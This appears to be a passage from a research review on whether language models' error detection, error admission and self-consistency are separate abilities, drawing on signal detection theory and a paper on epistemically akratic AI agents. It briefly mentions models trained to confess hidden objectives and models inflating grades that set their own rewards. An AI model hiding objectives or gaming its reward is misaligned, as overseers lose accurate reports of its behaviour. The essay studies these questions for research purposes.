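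Researchers who study models can also avoid much of the problem with extreme cases because, unlike neuropsychologists who study strokes, they can repeat an intervention many times and report all the results. Feng and colleagues did this with their 20 training runs.

### Willingness and skill

Even if admission and detection clearly dissociate, admission may not be an ability. Someone who can swim but stays out of the water lacks the willingness to swim, which is not a second swimming skill. Similarly, the fine-tuning that led GPT-4.1 to confess its hidden objectives almost certainly changed only its willingness to report them.

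Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish willingness from skill, because willingness should mainly affect the criterion and skill should affect sensitivity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this distinction to models' decisions about when to act. A hit means acting when the model should, and a false alarm means acting when it shouldn't. The study scores each question by how strongly the evidence favours acting, then plots how often the model answers yes as that score rises. A steeper curve means the model responds more sharply to the evidence. The score at which the curve crosses from mostly no to mostly yes serves as the criterion. If an instruction to be candid moved only the crossing point for admissions, it would have changed the model's willingness.

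By this standard, many of the largest changes in how often models admit errors are changes in willingness. Steering Llama towards "wrong" made it retract nearly all its answers and reduced its sensitivity. DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, and Cacioli acknowledges that a choice between keeping and withdrawing an answer may measure response style as much as monitoring.

Honest admission combines the ability to detect errors with a disposition to admit them, and training can alter the disposition alone. A habit of admitting errors is useful only if it is selective, which depends on detection. But a model that detects errors very well and has no habit of admitting them is of little use to someone relying on its answers. The objection therefore doesn't make admission unimportant or reduce it to detection.

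Self-consistency fits the label "ability" even less well. A researcher can make repeated samples agree perfectly by having the model always choose its most probable next word. This doesn't change the information stored in the model or the errors it can detect, so a dissociation between agreement and detection is easy to produce and is weak evidence of how many abilities a model has.

### Prompts, judges and formats

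Premise 1 requires that the two tasks differ only in the ability they test, but they usually differ in several other ways. A detection test may ask for "Y" or "N", while an admission test may have a second model judge whether a free-form reply admits an error. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other because it handles the formats differently, or because the second model misses some admissions. In one of Feng and colleagues' runs, the measured rate of admission was close to zero with one admission detector and very high with another.

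Confidence scales may introduce similar differences. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) varies the design of the scale models use to rate their confidence and measures metacognitive sensitivity under each design. Researchers need such comparisons before they can attribute a difference between two studies with different scales to the models.

Random error in the measurements also makes abilities look more separate than they are. A standard formula gives the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

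observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. If two tests measure the same ability but each has a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at only 0.5.

Measuring distinct abilities with the same method can make them look like one ability. A high correlation between scores from the same judges, like the evaluation and control scores in *MEDLEY-BENCH*, can result from one ability or from a bias that affects both scores.

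Researchers can address much of this by testing each ability in each format. They could ask for verdicts both as a yes or no and in free text, and score admissions both from free text and from a button that withdraws the answer. If scores on the yes-or-no verdicts and the button correlate, even though they test different abilities, the format is responsible. If the two verdict scores correlate with each other, and so do the two admission scores, the separation is more likely to be real. Measurement problems are a good reason to doubt a particular dissociation, but not to doubt that any could be found.

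### When the judge has less information than the answerer

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that reject an answer or could reject it. The philosophical paper *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) argues that keeping a conclusion can be the better policy for an AI agent even when its own self-assessment rejects that conclusion.

In Agolli's main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit one of its functions. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually faulty, but finds no specific mistake. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified accepts the warning, yet the agent still believes the conclusion. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that the belief isn't justified.

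The obvious remedy is a "veto", a rule that the agent must withdraw any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. The best defence of this rule is that an agent can't tell which warnings are misleading, because to do so it would have to be sensitive to errors it had failed to detect. Agolli replies that this defence assumes that any information the agent uses to keep or abandon conclusions is also available to its self-assessment. He distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to keep or abandon conclusions, and the information available to its self-assessment.

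He defines an agent as *dissociated* if it meets two conditions. First, its process for keeping or abandoning challenged conclusions uses an internal signal that carries information about whether its reasoning was sound. Second, its self-assessment has access neither to that signal nor to evidence of how well its decisions to keep conclusions have tracked sound reasoning.

Agolli illustrates the consequences with 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. The warning is accurate for the 900 conclusions based on faulty reasoning and misleading for the 100 based on sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a faulty one loses one point, and giving up either kind scores zero. The signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the faulty ones.

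| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Faulty conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to every warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore every warning | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Follow the signal, but let the self-assessment veto | 38 | 1 | 37 |

For the last policy, Agolli gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of an imperfect check on the reasoning. The self-assessment approves 60 of the 1,000 conclusions, 40 of which are sound, and rejects the other 940, 60 of which are sound. It is therefore right in 920 cases, or 92%. But its veto matters only in the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion that the agent would keep, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those, more than half.

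The rejected conclusions are still worth checking. If a check always reveals whether the reasoning was sound and deducts 0.2 points, checking the 101 disputed conclusions before reporting them scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points, compared with 57 − 44 = 13 for reporting them all unchecked. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative self-assessment should lead to scrutiny but not automatically to withdrawal.

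The signal in this example is very good, with a d' of about 3.3. Because faulty cases are nine times as common as sound ones, trusting the signal beats deferring only if a signal to keep the conclusion is more than nine times as likely in a sound case as in a faulty one. Here it is 19 times as likely. With a d' of 1.67, which Gemma's verdicts reached on trivia, and the usual assumptions about normal curves, the best possible score is about 17, and the agent must keep a conclusion only when the signal is very strong to reach it. With a neutral threshold, the agent would lose about 100 points, so an agent with an ordinary error signal could do much worse by trusting it than by deferring.

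The example also shows why developers should be careful about rewarding agreement between a model's answers and its judgments. The model can reach agreement by abandoning the conclusions its self-assessment rejects or by learning to approve whatever it keeps, and either change can make it better or worse. Agolli compares two imagined populations, each with 1,000 warned conclusions, 100 of them sound. In both, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects all 1,000, so the conflicts look identical. In the first population, 95 of the 140 are sound, so abandoning all 140 lowers the score from 50 to 0, while teaching the self-assessment to approve them raises the number of correct verdicts from 900 to 950. In the second, only 45 are sound, so abandoning all 140 raises the score from −50 to 0, while teaching the self-assessment to approve them lowers the number of correct verdicts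 from 900 to 850.

A reward for agreement can't distinguish these populations because it doesn't depend on which conclusions are sound. It may also remove the disagreements that showed which conclusions needed checking. Agolli notes that no study has yet trained a model for this kind of agreement, though some have found related problems, such as models inflating grades that determine their own rewards.

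He also says that no current system has been shown to be dissociated in his sense. Probes can recover information about errors that models fail to report, and a model's confidence predicts whether it will give up a challenged answer. But these studies measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound. They also do not show that such a signal guides the model after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. An agent could meet the definition even if its signal added nothing to what its self-assessment had learned from another source.

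### What would count as strong evidence

Agolli's proposed test of a dissociated agent is a useful model for experiments on detection, admission and correction. Researchers would first alter the internal signal while holding the warning fixed. This should change which conclusions the agent keeps but not its self-assessment. They would then alter the evaluator's track record while holding the signal fixed, which should change the self-assessment but not whether the agent keeps conclusions with a strong signal. A theory of what each process uses predicts both results, so the experiment tests more than whether two scores differ.

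For detection and correction, an equivalent result would need two interventions on the same model. The figures here are invented.

| | Sensitivity of verdicts, d' | Errors repaired once pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 1.5 | 30% |
| Intervention on detection | 2.5 | 30% |
| Intervention on correction | 1.5 | 60% |

Each intervention affects a different task, which rules out a single resource that helps both. Measuring detection with d' prevents a lower threshold for reporting errors from being mistaken for better detection. Pointing out the same errors each time keeps changes in detection from affecting the repair score. Researchers should also compare the repair rate with the success rate of fresh attempts at the same questions. The scores that stay the same matter as much as those that change, so the experiment must be large enough to rule out a substantial effect on the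 unchanged scores, which a statistically nonsignificant result alone doesn't do.

A change in how often the model admits its errors would show only that its willingness to admit them had changed. Evidence that admission is a distinct ability would require two interventions. One would make admissions better at separating wrong answers from right ones without changing the sensitivity of direct verdicts, and the other would make direct verdicts more sensitive without changing how well admissions separate the two. The experiment also needs a control behaviour, such as producing the meaningless phrase that Feng and colleagues tracked alongside admission.

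The pattern should then hold for new questions, in more than one format and across repeated training runs. Researchers should report every run, not just the most striking pair. They should also ask about the same error in several ways, because a model trained to approve its answers may learn only to report approval and still be able to locate the error when the question is worded differently. Agolli's last proposed experiment addresses this problem.
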